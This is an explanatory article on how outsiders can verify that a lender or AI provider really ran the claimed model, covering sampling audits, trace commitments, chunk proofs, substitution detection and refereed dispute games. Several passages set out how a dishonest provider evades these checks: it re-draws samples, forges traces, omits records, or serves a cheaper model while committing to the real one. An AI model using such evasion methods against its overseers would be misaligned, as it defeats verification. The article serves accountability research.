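The method needs very little computing time or storage. For 100,000 records, a laptop took 0.2 seconds to compute the commitments and less than 0.3 seconds to verify a receipt, and the list takes up about 6.7 megabytes. However, Karamuk and colleagues ran these tests on local servers, and the current version has not yet been used in production.

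The guarantee requires a random number that nobody can predict beforehand and anyone can verify afterwards. Nobody may be able to produce a second valid number for the same round. Karamuk and colleagues reject the random numbers that the Ethereum blockchain generates, because the participants who produce the last blocks of a period can bias them. At least one of the servers that the auditor relies on must also report honestly when the lender's list arrived. If all the servers colluded with the lender, the lender could register its list after seeing the random number, and the servers could backdate the receipts.

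### Drawing again until the sample looks good

A fair draw offers little protection if the lender can repeat it and hide the results it dislikes. Karamuk and colleagues consider a list of 1,000 items, ten of them bad, and a 10% sample. Sampling without replacement gives a 65% chance that the sample contains a bad item, so a dishonest party has a 35% chance of escaping detection. Suppose it registers five versions of the list, each in a different order and with its own sample, and shows the auditor only the version with the most favorable draw. The auditor catches it only if all five samples contain a bad item. The probability of that is 0.653^5, or about 12%, so the chance of escape rises to 88%.

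Widespread cheating is harder to hide in this way. With fifty bad items among the 1,000, five attempts raise the chance of escape only from 0.0045 to 0.022. The lender with 1,000 bad decisions, checked with a sample of 299, has a 5% chance of escaping on the first attempt and would need 14 hidden attempts to raise that chance above one half.

The lender could easily make fourteen attempts if it could make them in private. In some designs the provider derives the sample from a hash of its own commitments, so that it doesn't have to wait for anyone else. It can then keep changing one committed value until the new sample misses whatever it wants to hide. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) measured this attack on a protocol that checks randomly chosen parts of a single model run. With the small model GPT-2 on a laptop, each attempt took about 12.5 milliseconds. In one setting, two of the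 25 parts were bad and ten were checked, so a single fair draw would have caught the cheat 65% of the time. Over 200 trials, the attacker needed an average of three attempts per trial and never more than 16, which would take about a fifth of a second.

Lim and Yong conclude that the random value must come from an outside source after the provider has committed, and that an outside service must accept only one commitment for each request. Their software can accept an outside value, but whoever deploys the software has to provide the service that enforces the one-commitment limit.

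NoCherry enforces the limit through audit names. Before the audit, the regulator and the lender agree on its name, which consists of the lender's public key, a title and a sequence number. They also agree on the servers whose receipts the regulator will require. An honest server registers only one list under a given name. Since the regulator requires a receipt for the same list from every server, one honest server is enough to prevent two different lists from each getting a complete set of receipts.

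The lender could still abandon a draw. It learns the random number as soon as the regulator does, so before anyone asks for the receipts, it could claim that a server failed and start again under a new name. The claim would be plausible, because even with the better of two ways of choosing the round, 14 of 140 trials did not complete at all three servers. The regulator therefore asks the servers directly, after the draw, what they hold under the agreed name. If any of them holds a list that the lender signed, the audit uses that list, and the lender fails unless it can produce the full receipts and openings. This is harsh on an honest lender whose server really broke down. Drawing with a later random number would make such failures rarer, because the list would have more time to arrive.

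The rule does not stop a party that can create unlimited names and keys. A regulator can tie a licensed lender to one key because the lender has one legal identity, but an anonymous seller of model access can return under a new name and key.

### Decisions that are missing from the list

Sampling cannot show that the committed set is complete, because a missing decision can't be drawn. If the lender leaves 500 embarrassing refusals out of its list and commits to the other 99,500 decisions, each step of NoCherry still works as designed and the sample reveals no problem. Karamuk and colleagues acknowledge this and leave completeness to be checked with evidence from outside the protocol.

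The PCAOB standard for financial auditors explains that sampling recorded items cannot reveal omitted ones, and tells auditors to sample from a source that would include them. To find sales missing from the books, for example, an auditor can start from shipping documents and look for the matching entries. An auditor checking the lender could start from the credit bureau's log of the lender's requests, or from the letters sent to applicants, and ask for the matching records. Starting from the letters would also show whether the recorded outcome matches the one the applicant received.

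In a risk-limiting election audit, officials examine randomly chosen paper ballots by hand and continue, to a full count if necessary, until the sample strongly supports the reported winner. They draw the ballots using a manifest, which lists how many ballots each container holds. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) warns against taking the manifest from the same equipment that produced the electronic records under audit. The same problem arises when a list of lending decisions comes from the lender's own decision system.

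The sample cannot show whether any ballots are missing. According to *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017), a compliance audit tests this by checking the number of ballots, the lists of people who voted, the physical security of the ballots and the logs of who handled them. Bañuelos and Stark (2012), in *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies*, say a risk-limiting audit is "mere theater" unless there is strong evidence that the paper trail is accurate enough.

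An independent count can take longer than checking the sample. Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026), in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*, estimate that in large US states, at moderate margins of victory, preparing the manifest, which lists how many ballots are in each batch, takes 95% to 99% of the total audit time. They propose weighing or measuring the stacks of ballots to get a rough count without relying on software, then counting a few randomly chosen batches by hand to test the machines' exact figures. In their model, this makes the most efficient type of audit about 438 times faster for California at a 3% margin. A regulator could likewise compare the lender's total with a rough outside figure, then verify the exact count for a few randomly chosen days.

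Bañuelos and Stark also show how to sample when the manifest may be too short. The auditor needs an upper limit on the true total, such as the number of signatures in the voter lists, and draws random numbers up to that limit. If nobody can find the ballot for a number, the auditor treats it as the worst possible ballot for the reported result. In the loan example, suppose outside sources show that the lender received no more than 100,000 applications, and its list contains 99,500. The auditor draws 299 numbers between 1 and 100,000 and counts any number above 99,500 as a bad decision. The chance of drawing at least one of those 500 numbers is 78%.

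This works only if the limit is close to the true number of decisions. If an honest lender decided 100,000 applications and the auditor could establish only that there were no more than 105,000, about 14 of the 299 draws would land on gaps, and the lender would look guilty. An election audit can tolerate gaps if they are too few to change the winner, but an audit that fails the lender on a single bad decision has no such margin.

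Applicants can look for their own entries, which voters in a secret ballot usually cannot do. If the refusal letters include signed receipts, any of the 500 omitted applicants can expose the omission. Even if each has only a 1% chance of looking, independently of the others, the chance that at least one looks is 99.3%.

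## Can one decision be verified by checking only part of its computation?

Once a sample or a complaint has singled out a decision, someone has to check the run that produced it. If the lender uses a small scoring model, the simplest check is to repeat the whole run. If a large language model read the applicant's file and recommended a refusal, repeating the run takes expensive hardware and a copy of the weights, and a cryptographic proof of every step can take minutes or hours. Several designs therefore check only part of a run. The provider first commits to the execution trace and only then learns which parts it must open or prove, so it cannot compute just those parts correctly and invent the rest. The random choice of parts must be protected against repeated draws, just as a sample of decisions must.

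### Following one path back to the input

Anchuri and colleagues check a single random path through the network. The lender has already published a commitment to the model's weights. For the applicant's file, the test would run as follows:

1. The lender runs the model and sends the output together with a commitment to every activation in the trace.
2. The checker replies with a random number, which determines the path.
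3. The path starts at a random neuron in the output layer (a neuron is a unit of the network that holds one activation). The lender opens that neuron's value, the values of its parents, which are the neurons that feed into it, and the weights on the connections between them.
4. The checker recomputes the neuron's value from its parents and compares the result with the committed value.
5. The path moves to a randomly chosen parent, and the checker repeats the comparison there, layer by layer, until it reaches the input.

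The checker accepts the output only if every comparison succeeds. Each one tests whether

a_j = φ(Σ w_ij a_i),

where a_j is the neuron's value, the a_i are its parents' values, the w_ij are the committed weights and φ is a fixed function. Suppose a neuron has two parents with values 0.5 and 0.2, the weights are 1 and 0.5, and φ leaves positive numbers unchanged. The neuron's value must then be 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the lender committed to 0.9, the check fails.

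Anchuri and colleagues check neurons along a path that crosses every layer and ties the output to the actual input. They rejected the simpler method of picking isolated neurons from anywhere in the network and checking each against its parents, because in their experiments the differences between two models usually appeared only in the late layers. Similar models compute nearly the same thing in their early layers, so most of a substitute's early neurons would pass a check against the real model's weights.

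They tested the idea on ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights. One copy had been trained to tell dogs from cats and the other to tell dogs from squirrels. The researchers ran both copies on 3,522 pictures of dogs and followed 50 random paths for each picture. The two copies barely differed in the first layers, but the average difference along a path never fell below 0.070. The researchers also tested Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, by comparing its chat version with the base version it came from. The two versions' weights differ by only about 5% on average. Their activations differed by about 0.013 in the first of the 32 blocks and by 0.267 in the last.

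These figures support the test somewhat indirectly, because they compare the substitute's activations with the real model's activations, which a client would not have. The client can only check whether the values it receives are consistent with each other under the committed weights.

A more determined cheat could take its answer from a cheaper model and then invent a trace to fit the real model's weights. Anchuri and colleagues tried three ways of doing this:

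- They used gradient descent, which adjusts numbers in small steps towards a target, to reconstruct activations from an output. Over about 3.5 million paths through Llama-2-7B, the forged values never came closer than 0.373 to the real ones.
- They swapped the scores of the most and least likely next tokens and adjusted the activations to match. This came closer, with a smallest difference of 0.031.
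- They worked backwards through the weights of a very small network. No forged trace came within 0.0001 of the real one at every layer, but 73.3% came within 0.1.

The last result shows how much depends on the tolerance. A checker that allows for large rounding differences also makes forgery easier.

Checking only part of the computation is much faster than proving all of it. On the same machine, zkLLM, an earlier system that proves a whole inference cryptographically, took 388.3 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B. Committing to the trace took 5.8 milliseconds, and each opening added a small fraction of a millisecond. Verification took 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for zkLLM. The evidence is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with zkLLM's 183 kilobytes, and it shows the checker some of the model's weights and activations.

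This method is faster for the provider but gives less certainty. Anchuri and colleagues claim only what they call other-model soundness, which means the test detects a provider that ran a substantially different model and committed to that model's genuine trace. They leave open whether it can stop a provider that chooses any output it likes and then builds a trace to fit it.

In one such attack, the lender runs the right model, changes one activation in a middle layer, and computes everything after it correctly from the changed value. Only the changed neuron's value is now inconsistent with its parents' values, so the path reveals the change only if it includes that neuron. The chance of that is 1/N in a layer of N neurons. For a layer of 4,096 neurons, a width found in Llama-2-7B, detecting the change with 95% probability would require about 12,300 independent paths. At 3.4 megabytes per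 path, the evidence for one decision would total about 42 gigabytes.

Anchuri and colleagues consider models with only two possible outputs safer, because a cheat can then only flip the output. But the applicant fears a flip from approval to refusal, so this restriction doesn't seem to help her. Altering one neuron might be enough to cause that flip.

### Proving a few chunks completely

Lim and Yong divide the network into larger pieces, called chunks, and prove all the arithmetic inside the ones they select. Most chunks are about half a transformer block, the repeated unit of a language model. The provider commits to the values at every boundary between chunks. Neighbouring chunks share a boundary, so one chunk's output must be the next chunk's input. After the draw, the provider proves that each selected chunk turns its committed input into its committed output under the committed weights.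 The checker can verify these proofs without having the weights.

The provider must always prove the first and last chunks, because they link the trace to the prompt and the answer. Without them, a provider could present a valid piece of some other run. But these two proofs don't verify the middle. A provider can invent the values at a middle boundary and compute the last chunk correctly from there.

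Lim and Yong measured the resources needed for proofs on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights and 47 chunks. They proved the same run five times, varying the number of randomly chosen chunks. The last column is calculated from the 45 chunks subject to random selection.

| Chunks proved, including the first and last | Time to commit and prove | Proof size | Chance of covering one false middle chunk |
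|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.5 s | 0.07 MiB | 0% |
| 4 | 159.1 s | 1.25 MiB | 4.4% |
| 7 | 276.8 s | 1.77 MiB | 11.1% |
| 12 | 324.7 s | 5.08 MiB | 22.2% |
| 47 | 1,256.1 s | 25.98 MiB | 100% |

Proving seven of the 47 chunks takes 22.0% of the time needed to prove them all, but has only an 11.1% chance of including a given false chunk. These percentages differ because the provider has to commit to every boundary and prove both ends regardless of which chunks are sampled, and because chunks vary in size.

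The largest test used Llama-2-70B, with 70 billion weights and 163 chunks. The provider's side proved five of them in 21 minutes, and the checker needed 46 seconds. Two of the five were the compulsory ends, so three came from the other 161. If exactly one of those 161 is false, the chance that all three draws miss it is

(160/161) × (159/160) × (158/159) = 158/161,

which leaves a 3/161 chance, or 1.86%, of catching it. If the provider repeats the same cheat and each audit draws afresh, the chance of catching it at least once in k audits is 1 − (158/161)^k. This passes 95% at k = 160.

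The chance of detection accumulates over those 160 audits only if the provider keeps cheating. The applicant has just one run. For a 95% chance of finding a single false chunk in it, the applicant would need the provider to prove 153 of the 161 chunks, nearly the whole computation. The chance of detection rises quickly with the number of false chunks. With eight false chunks and 20 random draws, it is 66.3%. If the provider ran a different model throughout, almost every chunk would be false, and three draws would almost certainly expose it.

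Lim and Yong also reduced the proving time per request by packing several requests into one run. This works because proving time depends mostly on the model's weights and very little on the length of the text. Doubling the maximum length from 8 to 16 tokens raised TinyLlama's proving time only from 94.8 to 99.0 seconds. A run of twelve requests took 181.9 seconds to prove, or about 15 seconds per request. However, all twelve share one random draw, so a lender that packed twelve applicants together could not count this as twelve audits.

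### The model that was proved and the model that answered

Proof systems of this kind work with whole numbers, while language models normally use floating-point numbers, which computers round at each step. Lim and Yong therefore convert the model into an integer version and prove its computation. The proof can be valid even if the integer version behaves differently from the original model.

An early conversion of TinyLlama produced nonsense because it stored the values passed between blocks with only 12 bits of precision. Using about 24 bits fixed most of the problem. The researchers then ran the original and converted models on the same Wikipedia text and compared their top-ranked next tokens at 334,705 positions. The tokens matched at 84.8% or 84.9% of positions, depending on the data used to set the conversion. The differences add up over longer answers. In a small test with 16 prompts,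 only about a third of the eight-token continuations matched completely.

Nobody has measured how closely the 70-billion-weight model agrees with its integer version. The integer version took 13.5 hours to process an input of at most eight tokens, so no company would serve customers with it in this form. A provider could answer with the fast floating-point model and prove an integer replay later, but the proof would cover a different run from the one that produced the decision. A replay that also ended in "refuse" would give the applicant some evidence about the original decision, but if it ended in "approve", the lender could blame the conversion to integers.

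In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to close this gap by proving samples of the floating-point run itself. (FlashProve is a different system, which Song describes as proving a converted version of the model.) The provider's software is unchanged and records values as it runs. For each sampled block, the proof recomputes the result from the committed inputs and allows only as much rounding error as the provider has committed to for that operation. Every block starts from committed values, so the permitted errors do not accumulate across blocks. In tests on five models, the error limits wrongly rejected none of 1.85 million honestly computed blocks of mainly matrix arithmetic. One sampled proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds on a graphics chip.

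The method leaves a wide margin for cheating. At the default setting, it guarantees detection only when bad computation makes up at least half of the work in some part of the run. It takes 315 samples, in three groups of 105. A provider that cheats on half the work in one group escapes a single draw of samples with probability (1/2)^105. Song makes this probability so small to allow for a provider that secretly retries up to 2^64 times. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% raises the number of samples to 2,073 and multiplies the proving work by about 6.6.

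Song defends the default by pointing to the ways providers actually save money. For example, sending a request to a cheaper model makes every block bad. But the design explicitly does not cover small changes to the output by a provider that has already run the full computation. A lender that wanted to refuse one particular applicant would be in that position.

### Cheaper tests for a substituted model

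Two other designs drop the cryptographic proof of the arithmetic and add very little overhead to serving a model. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) commits to activations in their original grid-like arrangement instead of as one long list, which makes the openings faster to produce. The checker then recomputes selected values from the weights, so it needs a copy of the model but no graphics chip. On a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights, the method added 0.97% to the provider's time, and checking took 0.12% as long as the inference. It detected 96.02% of the attacks in tests, compared with 82.59% for TOPLOC, an earlier method that checks only the last layer.

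Some layers affect the output far more than others, and Baser and colleagues use statistics of the weights to guess which. If the checker always chooses those layers, a provider that knows the rule can tamper elsewhere. In their test, such a provider always had a way to escape a checker that never varied its choice, but only 3.98% of attacks both escaped and changed the output. When the checker chose layers at random, 19.82% of attacks escaped, and 10.62% both escaped and changed the output. They therefore combine the two approaches, so that the checker usually checks the layers where tampering does most harm but may check any layer. The method still cannot catch a change smaller than the tolerance.

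*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) describes a check on a summary of one layer. A separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, translates the layer's activations into a list of more distinct features, and the provider commits to the 32 strongest features at each position in the text. The checker opens random positions and compares their features with reference patterns for the advertised model. The test rejected all 17 substitutes that Liu tried against three models with up to 9 billion weights, including substitutes trained to imitate the real model's features. The extra time was at most 2.1% when the provider handled 32 requests together.

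Liu's comparison with an older approach shows why the provider must commit before the checker asks a question. In the older approach, the checker asks for internal values only after the provider has answered, so a dishonest provider can serve its customers from a cheaper substitute model and send the checker's question to the real one. All 11 substitutes that Liu tested this way passed, but all 11 failed when the provider had to commit first.

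The provider can still cheat by running both models, giving the customer the cheaper model's answer, and committing to features from the real one, because the commitment does not prove that the features came from the run that produced the answer. Liu estimates that this costs about 97% as much as honest service, so the provider would save almost nothing. The small saving does not deter a provider that has some other reason to change an answer.

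### When to demand the whole computation

Whether a partial check is enough therefore depends on what the challenger suspects. A customer who thinks a service has been sending requests to a cheaper model can rely on sampling, because such cheating affects most of each run and recurs over many requests. The applicant should demand a check of the whole computation if she suspects that the lender interfered with her decision in particular, because one false step could have decided her case.

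Proving every chunk can take less time than repeated sampling. If each audit checked seven TinyLlama chunks, 26 independent audits would be needed for a 95% chance of finding one false middle chunk. Those proofs would take about two hours, while proving all 47 chunks took 21 minutes. Lim and Yong's design lets a checker start with a sample and later demand the remaining chunks under the same commitments, so a failed or suspicious sample can lead directly to a full check. They have not tried this with the 70-billion-weight model.

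If an expert is allowed to see the weights, repeating the whole run on the original software is usually better still. It takes about as much computation as the original decision, and it tests the model the lender actually used instead of an integer copy.

The applicant should make her demand early, because a later proof under the original commitments needs the original trace. Anchuri and colleagues committed to about 50 million numbers for a single short input, and a lender is unlikely to keep that much for each of 100,000 decisions. It could run the model again to recover a deleted trace, but the new values would have to match the committed ones to the last digit. In Lim and Yong's tests on a graphics chip, 4 of 20 repeated runs with the same model and input produced different tokens from the first run.

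## How is a disagreement narrowed down to one disputed step?

Suppose an expert with access to the lender's model repeats the March run and gets "approve" where the lender recorded "refuse". The adjudicator may lack the hardware or skill to run the model and find out who is right. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes the simplest kind of challenge, in which the adjudicator repeats the whole computation, but a program on a blockchain is far too slow to run a large model. In refereed delegation, which Canetti and colleagues developed for cloud computing, the two parties compare intermediate results until they find the first step on which they differ. The adjudicator, called the referee in this literature, then computes only that step.

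### Finding the first difference

The two parties start from the same input and end with different outputs, so there must be a step that both began with the same values and finished with different ones. At most one of them can have computed that step correctly.

Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali (2026), in *Game of Coding*, work through an example with four steps, which produce the results z1, z2, z3 and z4. The provider commits to them in a Merkle tree:

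- a = H(H(z1) ‖ H(z2))
- b = H(H(z3) ‖ H(z4))
- r = H(a ‖ b)

The challenger builds a tree the same way from its own results and gets a different root. Both sides then reveal the two values below the root, a and b. They agree on a, and therefore on z1 and z2, but they disagree on b, so they reveal z3 and z4. If their values of z3 differ, the referee runs only the third of the four steps, starting from the z2 they both accept, and checks whose z3 matches the result.

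A longer computation needs surprisingly few extra rounds. Take a run of 1,000 operations, and let the parties divide the disputed stretch into ten parts each time:

1. The lender commits to the values it had after operations 100, 200 and so on up to 1,000. The expert's values match up to 600 and differ at 700.
2. The lender commits to its values after operations 610, 620 and so on up to 700. They match up to 640 and differ at 650.
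3. The lender commits to its values after each operation from 641 to 650. They match up to 646 and differ at 647.

The referee takes the values both sides accept after operation 646, performs operation 647, and rules for whoever has the right result. Three rounds are enough because 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. Halving the disputed stretch each time would take ten rounds, and a million operations split ten ways would take six. For T operations split N ways, the number of rounds is log T / log N, rounded up.

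An honest party wins whatever the other does during the search. If the expert pretends to disagree with a correct value, the search ends at an operation that the lender performed correctly, and the referee sees this. If the lender changes its values partway through, the new ones no longer match its commitments.

The result is reliable only if at least one party is honest. If both are wrong, the referee can eliminate whoever got the disputed step wrong, but the other party may have made a mistake later in the run. *Verde* (2025), which adapts the method to machine learning, therefore calls for providers that are unlikely to collude or to share a fault, as they might if they rented the same data centre. *Outsourcing Computation* (2019) does not require an honest party. It draws on the prisoner's dilemma to set payments so that two self-interested parties each do best by computing correctly.

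This method is already in use for AI. Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* reports that Verde checks evaluations for a prediction market called Judge. Two providers agree on the setup and run the same task. If their outputs differ, a two-stage search finds the first operation on which they disagree, and the referee performs that operation.

### A dispute in TAO, phase by phase

Optimistic rollups, the best-known users of refereed delegation, process transactions away from a blockchain and accept the results unless someone objects. They narrow a dispute to a single processor instruction. Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *TAO* that nobody can step through a program on a graphics chip this way, so their system stops at a larger unit, the operator, which is a mathematical function such as matrix multiplication. The models they tested have between 1,000 and 5,000 operators.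 *opML*, an earlier system, uses an approach between these two. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), it first finds the disputed unit of the program, then translates only that unit into simple instructions.

In TAO, before anyone uses the model, the owner lists its operators in a fixed order and publishes two Merkle roots, one for the weights and one for the graph, which records how the operators feed into each other. The owner also publishes limits on how far honest results may differ at each operator.

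To answer a request, the provider runs the model with its usual software and publishes

C = H(weights root ‖ graph root ‖ H(input) ‖ H(output) ‖ settings).

The settings include the type of chip, the software versions and the length of the challenge window. A coordinator, which can be a program on a blockchain or a trusted central service, holds the customer's payment. If nobody objects before the window closes, the coordinator releases the payment and the result becomes final.

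Anyone who has repeated the run and found a difference beyond the limits can open a dispute. The coordinator then freezes the provider's deposit. The provider divides the list of operators into N consecutive slices. For each slice, it publishes hashes of the input and output, with openings to show that the slice's operators and weights belong to the committed model. The challenger re-runs the slices and names the first one whose output is outside the limits. By naming it, the challenger accepts the earlier slices and the disputed slice's input. The provider then divides the disputed slice, and the two repeat these steps until one operator is left.

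The challenger chooses how to settle the dispute over this last operator. It can demand a proof that the provider's output lies within the largest rounding error the arithmetic allows, and the coordinator can verify that proof by itself. Or it can call a small committee, whose members each perform the operator, apply tighter error limits and decide by majority. For a long text, Yao and colleagues propose finding the earliest disputed token, then the disputed operator in that token's computation.

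They measured what a dispute costs when the parties halve the disputed slice each time:

| Model | Rounds | Challenger's computing, compared with one run | Blockchain fees (million gas) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 (classifies images) | 11 | 0.51 to 1.05 | 1.98 |
| BERT-large (classifies text) | 11 | 0.50 to 1.06 | 1.98 |
| Stable Diffusion v1-5 (generates images) | 12 | 0.39 to 1.24 | 2.07 |
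| Qwen3-8B (generates text) | 13 | 0.46 to 1.00 | 2.16 |

The challenger first runs the whole model once to discover the discrepancy. To find the disputed step, it then re-runs about half the model, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, which adds up to roughly one more run. The total ranges from about 1.4 to 2.2 runs because some operators take much more computing than others.

Finer slices reduce the number of rounds, which fell from about 11 to about 3 on BERT-large with 12 or more slices. Beyond six slices, however, disputes hardly got any faster, because the first round covers the largest stretch and takes most of the time. Yao and colleagues recommend 8 to 12 slices.

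TAO adds almost no overhead when nobody objects. The settings that make repeated runs more alike slowed Qwen3-8B by 0.3%, and posting a result took about 226,000 gas, the unit in which the Ethereum blockchain charges for computation. The two million gas for a dispute would cost less than a cent at the prices *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports for a cheap network built on Ethereum. But the TAO tests did not include network delays, and most of a real dispute with a dozen rounds would be spent waiting for the other side.

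### Letting a committee repeat everything

Each member of EigenAI's committee repeats the whole run and compares the final outputs, without narrowing the disagreement to one step. This works because EigenAI makes honest runs produce identical outputs. A committee of twenty therefore does twenty full runs, while TAO's committee runs only one operator.

Alves and colleagues intend the light audit, which carries no penalty, for routine monitoring. They suggest paying for it with small bounties funded by usage fees.

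In a full challenge, operators with larger deposits are more likely to get a seat on the committee. Several independent holders each keep a piece of the decryption key and release their pieces only to a trusted execution environment running the approved program, which erases the key after the re-run.

Alves and colleagues write that one honest verifier is enough to detect fraud, but the ruling depends on the committee's votes. An answer stands only if two thirds of the members confirm it, so a dishonest bloc of just over a third could cost an honest operator its deposit. The design assumes that honest participants hold at least two thirds of all the money deposited. If a corrupt committee did push through a false result, the last resort would be for the depositors to agree on a new version of the ledger that penalises the committee.

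VeriLLM greatly reduces the computation the committee has to do. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, but a checker already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens at once. Wang and colleagues estimate that checking takes about 1% of the computation needed to answer. In a test with a model of 7 billion weights, the checkers' runs and the blockchain records took 48 of the 1,372 milliseconds needed for a request.

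A scheduler picks the checkers with a random draw that anyone can verify. Each checker commits to its own intermediate values before it sees the provider's. A second draw selects which of those values each checker must reveal, so a checker that voted without doing the work is very likely to be caught and lose money. The checkers' majority vote then decides.

Even if 60% of all checkers are honest, a random committee of five has a dishonest majority 32% of the time. VeriLLM therefore allows a provider rejected by a small committee to appeal once to a larger one. In the example rules, a rejected provider loses 2 units. An appeal costs 8 more, but a provider that wins gets the 8 back and receives the normal reward of 6. Compared with not appealing, it gains 8 units if it wins and loses 8 if it doesn't, so appealing is worthwhile on average only if its chance of winning is above one half. When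 most checkers are honest, only honest providers meet this condition.

The second committee may have to be large. A 99% chance of a correct ruling requires 26 checkers if 80% of all checkers are honest, but 231 if only 60% are, according to a formula that Wang and colleagues derive. The example rules also let only the provider appeal, so a customer who thinks the committee wrongly accepted an answer would have to rely on one of the checkers to object.

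### Who can act as the challenger?

| Design | Who must be honest | What an outsider needs to challenge a result |
|---|---|---|
| Refereed delegation | One of the two parties, and the referee | A complete run of its own |
| TAO | At least one active challenger, and most of the committee if it votes | The weights, and hardware comparable to the provider's |
| EigenAI | Someone who raises the challenge, and holders of two thirds of the deposits | A reason to suspect the result, since the committee repeats the run |
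| VeriLLM | Most of all the checkers in the network | No route of its own, since the system selects the checkers |

TAO is built for open models, whose weights anyone can download. Without the lender's weights, the refused applicant cannot find a discrepancy or identify the slice that contains it. *Refereed Learning* (2025) studies how two competing parties could convince a weak referee of a model's properties when the referee can only query the model, and notes that known refereed delegation protocols do not seem to apply directly.

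To get round this in regulated settings, Yao and colleagues suggest giving authorised verifiers access to the model so that they can repeat the run. The applicant's challenger would then be an expert who gets access to the lender's model through a court or regulator. If the lender uses a small scoring model, the expert can repeat the run in seconds and has little need to search for the disputed step. Narrowing becomes useful when the expert and the lender get different results and the adjudicator has to decide between them. It also limits what the adjudicator sees. In *Optimistic TEE-Rollups*, Chan, Ding and colleagues (2025) narrow a dispute first to a layer of the model and then to one matrix multiplication. They point out that the parties usually need to reveal only the disputed intermediate values, not the customer's request. The challenger, however, still needs the request and the model.

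### Deadlines, deposits and penalties

A provider that expects to lose would rather stop answering than reach the last step. Each round in TAO therefore has a deadline, and a party that misses it loses the round.

The challenge window has to be long enough for an honest objection to arrive. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues explain that windows often last several days because a congested network or a hostile participant may delay messages. Chan and colleagues give seven days as typical. To avoid making customers wait, they propose accepting a result provisionally as soon as a trusted execution environment has signed it. The result would stay open to challenge, and they would require a zero-knowledge proof for a random sample of fewer than 1% of results.

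A seven-day challenge window would be useless to an applicant who complains in September about a decision made in March. A lender's window would have to last as long as the period for complaints, and any deposit would have to stay locked just as long. When operators leave the network, VeriLLM likewise holds their deposits for a fixed period, so that the money can still be taken if they lose a pending dispute.

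The size of the deposit depends on how likely the provider is to be caught. Let p be the probability that someone detects a false result, G the provider's gain if nobody does, and D the deposit it loses if somebody does. Both Alves and colleagues and Chan and colleagues use the condition that cheating does not pay if

p × D > (1 − p) × G.

At p = 5%, D must be more than 0.95/0.05 = 19 times G. At p = 1% it must be more than 99 times G, and at p = 50% it only has to exceed G. The 5% case can also be worked out by supposing that a provider cheats until it is caught. On average, 19 false results go undetected before it loses the deposit.

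Yao and colleagues also use 5% as an example, but they arrive at 20 times the saving instead of 19 because, in their calculation, a provider that substitutes a cheaper model keeps the saving even if it is caught. They also allow for mistaken penalties, which weaken the deterrent because honest providers risk them too. If 1% of honest results led to a penalty, the deposit would have to be 25 times the saving.

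This arithmetic works for a provider that cheats to save on computing. Yao and colleagues argue that it is unprofitable for a provider to nudge the computation towards a particular answer, because crafting the changes costs far more than the fee for the task. But they count only the fee as the provider's income. Someone who wanted a particular loan refused, or a particular bet settled, could gain much more than the fee, and it is hard to set a large enough deposit when no outsider can estimate that gain.

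### Why nobody may bother to check

The probability p depends on whether anyone finds it worthwhile to check. When a provider rarely cheats, others have little reason to check, a problem known as the verifier's dilemma.

Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, analyse it as a game. Checking a result costs C. A checker who finds a false result receives the provider's deposit D, while a checker who lets one through loses L. If the provider cheats with probability q, checking is worth qD − C on average and not checking is worth −qL. Checking therefore pays only if

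q > C / (D + L).

*opML* (2024) gives the same threshold and concludes that people who check for profit will never catch a provider that cheats less often than this. But if nobody checks, the provider has reason to cheat more, which makes checking profitable again. In the equilibrium that Mamageishvili and Felten calculate, the provider cheats with probability C/(D + L) and the checker checks with probability G/(D + G).

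Suppose the provider gains $1 by substituting a cheaper model, checking costs $1, the deposit is $19, and the checker loses nothing by staying idle. The provider then cheats on about 5.3% of results, and the checker inspects 5%. Raising the deposit to $190 reduces cheating to about 0.5%, but checking also falls to about 0.5%, despite the larger reward, because there is less cheating to find.

Adding checkers does not help either. The chance that at least one of them checks a claim stays the same, because each relies on the others and would have to share the reward. In an example with $1 billion at stake, a single checker checks 99.9% of claims. With twelve, each checks 44%, and false claims become nearly four times as common, though still extremely rare.

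Mamageishvili and Felten expect some people to check out of principle or to protect their reputation, so real systems may do better than the model. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) adds that the dilemma had not yet caused practical trouble, because rollups at the time did not let outsiders process transactions. The paper proposes random compulsory checks, which keep p above a fixed minimum without requiring everything to be checked. TAO includes such checks and pays for them from user fees.

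Another reply is to pay people for checks that find nothing wrong. Mamageishvili and Felten would require checkers to publish their results for randomly selected claims, and a checker would have to do the whole computation to find out whether a claim had been selected. VeriLLM requires checkers to reveal their own intermediate values, which has a similar effect. Mamageishvili and Felten also consider having the system's designer plant false claims for checkers to find. In the $19 example, however, planted errors would have to make up more than one in 19 results.

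A system could also appoint official watchers. *Accountable Safety for Rollups* (2022) objects that they become a central point of failure, which an attacker can bribe or cut off from the network. A financial regulator might resist bribes better than an anonymous node, but it would still have to find staff to do the checking.

The applicant has much more to lose than these checkers. If a wrongful refusal costs her $5,000 and an expert's re-run costs $500, the re-run is worth paying for whenever she thinks the chance of an error is above 10%, even without a reward. Applicants like her could do the checks that profit-seekers leave undone, if they can afford to.

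Deposits make this harder. In TAO, the challenger must also put down money, and loses both the deposit and the computing expense if the challenge fails. The rule is meant to deter groundless challenges. It burdens a challenger who has the model very little, because they can repeat the run before risking the deposit. The applicant can't do that, so she has to guess whether she is right. Suppose the deposit is $1,000 and she thinks she has a one-in-five chance of being right. She would need to gain more than $4,000 from winning to break even, and she must have $1,000 to spare. The deposit therefore keeps out people who can't check their case as well as people who know their case is groundless.

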